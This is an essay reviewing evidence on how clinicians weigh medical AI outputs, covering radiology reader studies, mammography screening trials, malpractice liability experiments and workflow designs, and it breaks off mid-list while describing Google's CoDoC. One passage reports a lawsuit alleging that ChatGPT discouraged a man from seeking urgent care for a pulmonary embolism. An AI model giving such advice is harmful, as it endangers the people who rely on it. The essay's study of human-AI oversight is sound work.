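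In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how well radiologists weigh an AI's output. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without the AI's probabilities and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced chest specialists.

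The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and the radiologists would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did not ignore the AI. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, moved their estimates about 4% closer to the experts' answers.

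To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues analysed the 68 radiologists who had read the same X-rays both with and without AI. The model that best described their behaviour was

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's odds ÷ base-rate odds)

Both weights should be 1 if the evidence is independent. A radiologist who followed this formula in the head scan example would reach about 43%, which is a weight of advice of 0.38. That is well below the 80% or 90% that the calculation supports, and slightly below the average of the two estimates.

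Radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight (0.26), and they also treated it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 50%, the AI estimates 30%, and the base rate is 10%. If the AI's estimate already includes what the radiologist saw, the right answer is 30%. But a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will raise their own estimate, because 30% is three times the base rate. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to 59%.

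Giving an AI too little weight loses some of its benefit but should not, by itself, make decisions worse. Double counting can make them worse, and the results fit this explanation. The AI helped when it rated a condition as very unlikely and did harm when its estimate was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. Software that refers only selected cases to a clinician is based on the same idea.

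That conclusion assumes that radiologists will keep making these mistakes. The participants had seen fifty worked examples and passed a comprehension test, but had not used this AI for months or learned how its errors turned out. The result also may not apply to an AI that can explain itself or discuss a case.

### Who gains, and what changes with experience

Radiologists who know how often they are wrong may be better at deciding when to follow an AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment across 15 findings. Average accuracy on these findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, and less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those who were better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, also gained more. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration was associated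 with an extra gain of about half a percentage point, roughly as large as the average gain.

The finding makes sense, because a radiologist who is always certain can't tell which cases to reconsider. But it is an association, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from chance in several of Martin's alternative analyses, including one that used a different measure of calibration.

In everyday practice, the weight clinicians give to AI outputs can change a lot over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all.

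It is unclear whether the radiologists got better at weighing the AI's output. They may have learned that it was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is too crude a measure to show how many clots the radiologists missed or how many patients received unnecessary blood thinners.

### Whether the combination beats the better partner

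Hospitals usually justify human review by saying that a clinician and an AI together will do better than either alone. Proving this takes more than showing that AI helps clinicians. If a doctor is right 70% of the time, the AI 90% and the doctor with AI 80%, the AI helps the doctor, but patients would be better off with the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments in medicine and many other fields. On average, humans and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan (2024), where the research took place, combinations often fell short on decisions but showed more promise on creative tasks. They also tended to do better when the humans were already more accurate than the AI. All the experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested systems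 much weaker than today's.

In the best-known medical example, from later in 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 US doctors written cases to diagnose and let half of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only their normal resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

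In later trials, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but they did not outperform the AI alone. In 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on decisions about managing patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Selin Everett and colleagues then tested a chatbot that compared its assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where they differed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% with conventional resources and 90% for the AI alone.

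In experiments, dermatologists who used CORA to answer dermatology questions did worse than CORA alone, while clinicians who used AI to read knee scans did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone.

Independence may explain much of this difference. The knee clinicians could draw on more than the scan, while the dermatologists had little information that CORA lacked. If this explanation is right, clinicians will have less to add as AI improves, unless they have information the AI doesn't.

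*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) compares its mathematical conditions for successfully combining humans and machines with seven clinical studies that recorded the clinician's answer before showing the AI's.

### Letting an AI score decide how many radiologists look

A workflow can partly settle in advance how much weight an AI output gets, so radiologists don't have to decide how much to trust each one. In most European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could select which mammograms needed two readers.

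The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. As AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains, the AI gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in that group, and a second read those with a score of 10. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

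In the trial reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Many were missed at screening or grew quickly afterwards.

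Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if its interval cancer rate could not plausibly be more than 20% higher, and it met this target. AusDoc's headline overstates the result, because the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase.

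Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared stayed at 98.5%. Most of the rise came from extra detections. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI (338 versus 262), but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra detections may be cancers that would have appeared years later, and some might never have caused trouble. Longer follow-up could help separate the two.

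MASAI is still the best evidence here that a workflow can give an AI substantial weight without making care less safe. In the AI group, the AI both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the benefit.

Germany's PRAIM study, reported by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, but they could use AI software that labelled some mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram clear and the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted the radiologist to look again.

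Radiologists screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and called back a similar share of women for further tests. The second-look alert appeared for 3,959 mammograms. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected almost three-quarters of the alerts, and nobody could say how many of those women had cancer without longer follow-up.

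PRAIM was larger than MASAI but provides weaker evidence about cause and effect. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the women in the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The study also did not report interval cancers. Every mammogram still had two readers, so the study could not show that a single reader was enough.

### A second radiologist or an AI as a check

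Two people read each emergency head scan at a Stockholm hospital. The first, usually a doctor in training, reports the scan straight away, and a fully qualified radiologist checks it within a few days. Järlevi and colleagues studied whether an AI could do the second reader's job, using 3,902 scans, of which 176 had a bleed.

| Reader | Bleeds found | Bleeds missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
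| First reader | 152 | 24 | 86.4% |
| Best AI alone | 159 | 17 | 90.3% |
| Second reader | 168 | 8 | 95.5% |
| First reader and best AI, simulated | 169 | 7 | 96.0% |
| Second reader and best AI, simulated | 174 | 2 | 98.9% |

Järlevi and colleagues calculated that the first reader with the best AI would do about as well as the second reader, but no radiologist saw the AI's output. They assumed the radiologist would accept every correct flag and dismiss every false alarm, and they describe the result as an upper limit. If the first reader accepted only 11 of the 17 correct flags on missed bleeds, sensitivity would be 92.6%, well below the second reader's.

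The figures also allow a rough test of whether the AI and the first reader made unrelated errors. If they did, the best AI, which found 90% of all the bleeds, should have found about 22 of the 24 that the first reader missed, but it found 17. Bleeds that are hard for a trainee to see are apparently also harder for the AI, but it still found enough of them to be a useful check.

Which AI product was used mattered more than whether a human or an AI did the second check. The other two programs each found only three of the first reader's 24 misses. The comparison also leaves out much of what a second radiologist does, which is to examine the whole scan and perhaps find a fracture or a stroke, while the AI looks only for bleeding. But a second reading that arrives days later may be too late for a patient who is bleeding now, and an AI could flag the bleeding within minutes.

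### Whether an AI is a peer

Philosophers have long debated what to do when someone as well informed and capable as you disagrees with you. David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who work out how to split a restaurant bill evenly. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer, because neither has reason to think the other made the mistake.

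A radiologist and an AI are not in this position, because they often have different information and make different kinds of errors. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, point out that it is hard to establish that two people are peers, and harder when one of the two is an AI, to which ideas such as intelligence and freedom from bias barely apply.

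An AI output deserves weight to the extent that it is reliable and adds something the clinician did not already know. Like a blood test result, it can reasonably change a clinician's mind even if the AI is not a peer.

Pozzi and colleagues reach a similar position by criticising three common answers to what clinicians should do when they disagree with an AI: defer to it, overrule it, or ask another doctor. In their view, the first two wrongly treat either the AI or the clinician as an authority whose opinion replaces the other evidence instead of adding to it.

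A hypothetical case shows problems with three ways to resolve a disagreement between a doctor and an AI. A 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small clot in the lung. An AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the experienced Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Deferring to PE-TER would ignore the patient's stable condition and fear of another bleed, which only Dr Parker knows about. Guidelines that let Dr Parker overrule PE-TER do not explain when she should. Consulting another doctor could take too long, or that doctor could suggest a third treatment.

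Pozzi and colleagues recommend working out what the disagreement is about before settling it. Dr Parker's judgement and PE-TER's output may be based on different evidence, or may give the same evidence different weight. They may also assume the same chances of a clot growing and of a bleed but differ on which would be worse. The odds calculation can help only with disagreements about evidence, because how bad a bleed would be depends on the patient.

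Their suggestion that Dr Parker might choose a short course of blood thinners, partway between her own plan and PE-TER's, is less convincing. That may be a good treatment, but being in the middle doesn't make it one, any more than it made 50% the right estimate for the head scan. If the clot is dangerous, a short course may be too little, and if it is harmless, the patient takes on the risk of treatment without any benefit.

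They also conclude that no standard procedure should govern every disagreement. This is persuasive for complicated treatment decisions like Dr Parker's, but less so for narrow tasks that a hospital repeats thousands of times, where researchers can test a fixed rule, as the MASAI trial did.

Asking another doctor only when the clinician and the AI disagree also misses errors that both make. In Stockholm, the first reader and the best AI missed the same seven bleeds, so no disagreement would have prompted a second opinion. Agreement does not always justify more confidence, either. If the base rate of bleeds is 10%, and a radiologist and an AI each put the chance of a bleed at 80% using independent evidence, the true chance is over 99%. If both are reacting to the same bright spot, it is still about 80%, and a radiologist who treats the AI's agreement as confirmation may stop looking too soon.

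## How following or overriding the AI changes who is blamed

A radiologist who has worked out the odds of a bleed may still worry about who will be blamed if the decision turns out badly. If courts treat doctors who override an AI more harshly than doctors who follow it, doctors have a reason to move towards its output whether or not it is right.

### Eight scenarios from 2019

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) sets out doctors' likely legal liability, although there was almost no case law at the time. In one example, a hospital AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI may recommend the usual dose or an unusual one, its advice may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may follow or reject it.

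| AI recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient | Predicted legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Right | Follows | Does well | No liability |
| Usual care | Right | Rejects | Harmed | Liability |
| Usual care | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | No liability |
| Usual care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No liability |
| Unusual care | Right | Follows | Does well | No liability |
| Unusual care | Right | Rejects | Harmed | No liability |
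| Unusual care | Wrong | Follows | Harmed | Liability |
| Unusual care | Wrong | Rejects | Does well | No liability |

Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* says that doctors are liable only if they depart from the standard of care and the patient is injured as a result. The whole table follows from this rule. Whether the AI was right does not in itself affect liability, and a doctor who gives the usual dose is not liable in any row.

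Price and colleagues concluded that AI was legally safest to use as a "confirmatory tool". A doctor loses nothing by accepting advice that matches usual care, but acting on any other advice adds legal risk, however good the advice is. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always rejects the advice harms 90 patients and is liable to none, while one who always follows it harms ten but could be liable to all ten.

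They saw this as a loss for patients, because an AI that outperforms doctors has to disagree with them sometimes. They also advised doctors to ask their malpractice insurers how they cover AI use.

### If using AI becomes normal practice

MedTech Dive reported that Price and colleagues expected AI to become part of the standard of care eventually. According to HealthExec, they thought relying on an AI would become a defence well before clinicians could be found at fault for rejecting one, because negligence law changes slowly.

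If relying on the AI became a defence, a doctor who followed wrong advice to give an unusual dose would no longer face the liability in the seventh row. Doctors could then follow or reject unusual advice without much legal risk. If courts later began to hold doctors liable for rejecting unusual advice that was right, the case in the sixth row, they would reverse the incentive of 2019. Following the AI would be legally safe in every row, and rejecting it would risk liability whenever the patient came to harm.

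Both choices could be defensible for a long time. US courts often accept care that a respectable minority of doctors would give, so doctors who keep to older practice should have a defence for some years after most of their colleagues have changed.

The scheme suits drug doses better than scans, because chemotherapy drugs have usual doses but whether a particular head scan shows a bleed has no usual answer. The standard of care is to read the scan carefully, and a correct AI flag may persuade a jury that a careful reader would have seen the bleed.

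### A chemotherapy dose judged by laypeople and doctors

Jurors may not reason as legal scholars expect. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this in March 2020 by having a representative sample of US adults each read one of four versions of the ovarian cancer case. The AI recommended either the usual 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed or rejected the recommendation.

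The patient was harmed in every version, so the AI was wrong when the doctor followed it and right when the doctor rejected it. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, and higher ratings meant less blame. Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 answers after excluding about a third of participants, nearly all for failing comprehension questions. The results held when they included those participants.

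In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 doctors from four German university hospitals. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often settles whether the care was good enough, so doctors' views matter there roughly as jurors' views do in the US.

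| AI recommends | Doctor | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Follows | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose | Rejects | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Follows | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Rejects | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

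All four groups gave their lowest ratings to the doctor who gave an unusual dose when the AI had advised the usual one. The 2019 analysis would predict this, since that doctor went against both the AI and normal practice.

The bottom two rows are more informative because they cover cases where the AI's advice conflicts with normal practice. The 2019 analysis implies that a doctor who rejects the unusual dose should avoid blame and one who gives it should be blamed. The American participants in 2020 leaned slightly the other way. In the later samples, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These participants already seem to see both following and rejecting unusual advice as defensible.

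Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting usual-care advice shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two studies. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the studies also worded the question differently, so the comparison is only a rough one. German doctors were more lenient overall towards their fictional colleague, and they rated following the AI equally highly whether the dose was usual or not.

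Nearly all the averages are above the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant found most of these decisions fairly reasonable. A rating of 4.55 doesn't measure a doctor's chance of losing in court.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI caught

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues had 652 people judge a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed and 682 judge one sued for missing a cancer. Participants gave something closer to a verdict by saying whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

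Each participant read one of five versions. In some versions, participants also read either that 1% of the scans the AI passed as clear had an abnormality, or that half of the scans it flagged had none. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient in each version.

| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
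|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist missed the same bleed in every version. When the AI had detected it, about 17 more participants in every 100 sided with the patient than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, slightly fewer participants sided with the patient than when there was no AI, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

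Some of the extra blame may be deserved, because the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, and negligence depends partly on what a doctor did with the information available. But unlike the radiologist, the participants knew that the flag was correct.

Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". Telling people about the AI's errors helped the radiologist considerably in the brain-bleed case and somewhat less in the cancer case.

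The 1% figure understandably helped, because if an AI that rarely misses a bleed missed this one, the bleed was probably hard to see. The reaction to the false alarms is harder to justify, because a flag that is right half the time is a strong reason to look carefully. Perhaps participants were reminded that radiologists have to dismiss a lot of flags.

A 50% false-alarm rate is realistic, since two of the three programs compared in Stockholm had rates close to that. But a radiologist's lawyer would need the rate for the software the radiologist used, preferably measured at the same hospital, and a hospital that never counted its false alarms could not provide it.

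### Reading the scan once or twice

The same team published a second experiment in Nature Health in March 2026. In its scenario, a 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with stroke symptoms. An AI correctly flags the head scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleeding. The treating doctor therefore gives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsens the bleed and causes irreversible brain damage.

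The 282 participants each read one of two versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it alone, then again with the AI's output, and reached the same conclusion both times. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice.

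The result for two readings is close to the 56.3% in the earlier experiment's version without AI, so reading the scan alone first seems to have removed the penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore the reasons. Participants may have seen the extra reading as a sign of care. The two versions differed in both the number of readings and whether the first was independent, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Bernstein describes a trade-off between extra reading time and lower legal risk in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026).

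Before reading the case, participants read a short statement of the law, which requires radiologists to use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use in the circumstances, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). Three-quarters still blamed the radiologist who read once. Telling jurors only that overriding an AI is not negligent in itself, a weaker version of the protection the AMA wants, might therefore do little once they had heard about the AI's flag.

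### From blame to deference

Baird expects radiologists to respond by disagreeing with AI less often. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. Patients would then face more anxiety and follow-up tests. If he is right, the threat of blame leads clinicians to give AI outputs more weight and catch fewer AI errors. Researchers have measured only some of the steps in this argument.

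The best-supported finding is that mock jurors blame a radiologist more for missing something the AI caught than for missing it without AI. This held for both diseases in the NEJM AI experiment. But a radiologist deciding whether to follow a flag also needs to know how jurors would judge following a wrong one, which could lead to an unnecessary operation. Neither radiology experiment tested this. The closest evidence is from the chemotherapy experiments, where participants were fairly lenient towards doctors who followed wrong advice.

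Even a large penalty for overriding the AI does not always make following it legally safer, because legal risk also depends on how likely each choice is to harm the patient. Suppose that, once harm has occurred, half of jurors would blame a doctor who followed the AI and three-quarters would blame one who overrode it. If following has a 30% chance of causing harm and overriding has a 10% chance, the risk of both harm and blame is 15% for following and 7.5% for overriding, so the doctor should still override. If following has only a 12% chance of causing harm, that risk falls to 6%, and the legally safer choice is slightly worse for the patient. The incentive to follow the AI therefore matters most when the two choices carry similar risks of harm.

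Doctors also have to know about the penalty, or at least fear it. There is reasonable evidence that many do, though it is self-reported. In the survey of teleradiologists by Del Gaizo and colleagues, about a third felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the AI. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast-imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. It adds that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images, where a patient's lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist dismissed. By November 2026, the warning had also appeared in the general press, in Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

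But doctors also fear blame for following an AI. In interviews about psychiatry for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, participants worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation, but one also said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be "the psychiatrist's fault". Doctors who expect blame either way have less reason to defer to the AI than doctors who expect it only for overriding.

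The claim that fear of blame changes doctors' decisions has the least support, since no experiment described here measured that effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a related prediction, that doctors will order extra tests to resolve ambiguous AI outputs, "plausible but untested". Hardly any of the teleradiologists trusted the AI when it disagreed with them, which suggests that they were not deferential. Deferring to the AI to avoid blame is another possible reason why the radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues rejected fewer of the AI's positive results over time. A direct test would have radiologists read similar scans with and without being told that a court could later see the AI's output.

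If doctors do defer, the effect on patients depends on what the doctors would otherwise have done. Suppose software flags 100 scans for possible bleeds, and 50 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who isn't worried about lawsuits dismisses 45 of the false alarms but also two real bleeds. A worried radiologist dismisses 30 false alarms and one real bleed. With the worried radiologist, 15 more patients get unnecessary follow-up, but one more bleed is found in time. That is probably a good exchange if the follow-up is another scan and a bad one if it is brain surgery.

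The pressure should also be weaker when the AI has missed something. A radiologist who sees a bleed on a scan that the AI marked as clear has little legal reason not to report it, because sharing the AI's mistake did not significantly reduce blame in the basic version of the experiment. The threat of lawsuits should therefore weaken radiologists' checks on the AI's false alarms more than their checks on its missed disease. This could change if courts regularly hear how rarely an AI misses anything. In the brain-bleed case, the 1% figure cut the share siding with the patient to 34%, which would make agreeing with an all-clear look much safer legally.

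### What mock jurors cannot show

The participants in these experiments each read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and expert testimony from both sides, receive a judge's instructions and discuss the case together.

Jury discussion could make the penalty larger. If juries of 12 were drawn at random from people like those in the brain-bleed experiment, a majority would initially favour the patient in about 56% of juries when there was no AI and about 92% when the AI had caught the bleed. If juries always ended up agreeing with their initial majority, the 17-percentage-point gap seen among individuals would grow to 36 points among juries. But the penalty could shrink if a good expert witness explained why a careful radiologist dismisses many flags.

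Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. If a doctor clearly followed the standard of care, a judge can end the case before trial, whatever jurors might have thought about the AI. This would probably protect the doctor who rejected the 4,500 mg dose. Judges are less likely to end disputes over scans this way, because experts can disagree about whether a careful reader would have seen the bleed. Jurors' likely reactions still matter in cases that settle, because both sides bargain with a possible trial in mind.

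The radiology experiments also cover only missed findings, and the chemotherapy experiments use a single case of one cancer. The patient has been harmed in all of these experiments, but a doctor who correctly overrides a false alarm will rarely be sued.

### Lawsuits, complaints and claims so far

Real cases cannot yet settle how following or overriding the AI changes who is blamed. Tacconelli and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that they used invented cases because there were too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most of the known lawsuits are at an early stage, and several concern uses of AI other than a clinician's review of an output.

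Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة* (2026) describes two US lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to it. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery, and one alleges that TruDi gave the surgeon inaccurate information about where the instruments were. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its parent company says there is no evidence linking the AI to the injuries. On 21 September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over the disclosure of redacted parts of its documents, but it did not decide whether the system caused any harm.

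In the nH Predict lawsuit against UnitedHealth, a federal court in March 2026 partly granted the plaintiffs' request for documents on how the insurer used the software and trained its staff. The court did not decide the allegations, but such orders could matter for accountability because they may reveal what a company knew about its system, which a reviewing clinician usually can't find out.

If no clinician reviewed the output, the AI's maker is the obvious target for blame. The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) reports that Scott Winters sued OpenAI and its chief executive in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a pulmonary embolism.

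*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that the first negligence claims identifying AI as a possible factor have reached NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the health service in England. The article advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and to have a reason for accepting it beyond the fact that the AI made it.

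Professional regulators have also received few complaints. HSJ, a British health-service magazine, reported that the General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025 and one in 2026 by the time of the report.

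These figures do not show whether overriding an AI is riskier than following it, because they do not separate the two. They also do not show how often clinicians used AI without a complaint, so nobody can calculate a complaint rate. "Possible factor" may mean only that software was running when something went wrong. The numbers will probably rise as more clinicians use AI and older injuries turn into claims, even if AI makes care safer. To learn whether overriding carries a legal penalty, insurers and health services would have to record, for each claim, the AI's output, whether the clinician saw it before deciding, and whether they followed it.

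## Whether workflow design can make clinician review effective

A hospital could collect much of that evidence by recording each clinician's view before the AI's output appears. This might also improve the review, because a clinician who has committed to an answer can compare it with the AI's.

### Judging the case before seeing the output

In this design, the software hides the AI's output until the clinician enters an answer, then lets the clinician keep or change it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this order with showing the AI's opinion first, using 70 US physicians working through written cases. Average scores were similar, but the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient.

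Judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. At 92 seconds per case, a doctor with 40 cases a day would need about an extra hour each day.

The AI scored higher than the unaided physicians, so anything that increased its influence was likely to raise scores. This makes the results weak evidence against judging first. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how many wrong outputs clinicians would catch with each order. Judging first should help most when the clinician has information the AI lacks.

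Recording physicians' first answers also lets a hospital count how often those answers improve or get worse after physicians see the AI's opinion. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's opinion, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Reading the scan alone first also seemed to reduce how much mock jurors blamed the radiologist.

The AI must also produce its output without access to the clinician's answer. In the trial, physicians pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If the clinician's answer influences the AI's output, agreement between the two is falsely reassuring. A hospital can avoid this by running the AI separately and hiding its output until the clinician has answered.

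### Prompts that make the clinician stop and think

A reflection prompt interrupts the clinician, for example by asking for one finding that doesn't fit the AI's diagnosis, or by imposing a short wait. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such interruptions on 199 people who used an AI to choose healthier ingredients for meals. People who were interrupted followed wrong advice less often than people who were only shown explanations, but the designs that worked best got the lowest ratings. The participants were not clinicians, and nobody's health depended on their choices.

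Clinicians can easily skip optional reflection. Everett and colleagues' chatbot invited physicians to discuss each case, but 14 of the 43 who judged the cases before seeing the AI's opinion typed only what the trial required. All 14 still changed at least one answer after reading that opinion.

Clinicians may stop paying attention to a prompt that appears on every case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends deliberate friction at important moments, but it also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an AI's requests stop reading them. Much of its evidence comes from software developers, though a doctor who signs drafts all day has a similar job. Ten seconds of reflection on each of 100 cases takes about 17 minutes, and by the hundredth case the doctor may click through the prompt without thinking. Hospitals would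 probably do better to reserve prompts for decisions that could cause serious harm, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Showing uncertainty or hiding the output

Software can display the AI's confidence in each output, so that clinicians check doubtful ones more carefully. It can also remind them of the AI's overall accuracy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined both measures for physicians using a language model, with colour-coded confidence signals for each case.

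The evidence on such displays is mixed. Strong and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of explanations or uncertainty. Of these, 38 reported better understanding or accuracy, but 22, including some of the same studies, found that some formats made the task more mentally demanding or led people to rely on the AI too much.

The format of an AI's output can affect whether clinicians follow its errors. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025) cites researchers who suggested that software reading heart tracings should list several possible diagnoses, partly to keep doctors alert. But a 2026 experiment with radiologists, reported in HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, found that such lists made them more likely to follow a language model's wrong suggestions, and that step-by-step reasoning worked best. Language models and heart-tracing software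 may need different displays, so a hospital should test the display its clinicians will use.

Hiding doubtful outputs from clinicians is a stronger measure. The knee-scan researchers estimated that hiding outputs in the confidence range where the AI misled clinicians most often would reduce automation bias by about 42%. Saadeh and colleagues describe the strategy as reportedly effective, but the researchers calculated this figure from the original readings and did not test clinicians with the outputs hidden.

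Hiding an output also removes any help it would have given. If 100 doubtful outputs would lead clinicians to correct 12 mistakes and make 8 new ones, hiding those outputs would result in four more mistakes than showing them. When an output is hidden, the screen should state that the AI has no reliable result, because a clinician could mistake a blank for an all-clear.

### Letting an algorithm choose between the AI and the clinician

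Another design decides who should handle each case. CoDoC, developed at Google, is a small program that works alongside an existing AI. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, describe how it works:

1. Developers collect past cases, typically a few hundred. For each, they need the AI's confidence score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), a clinician's reading, and the true answer, for instance from a biopsy.
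2. CoDoC learns how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at different scores.
3. When a new patient's image arrives, the AI scores it and CoDoC receives the score. It never needs the image.
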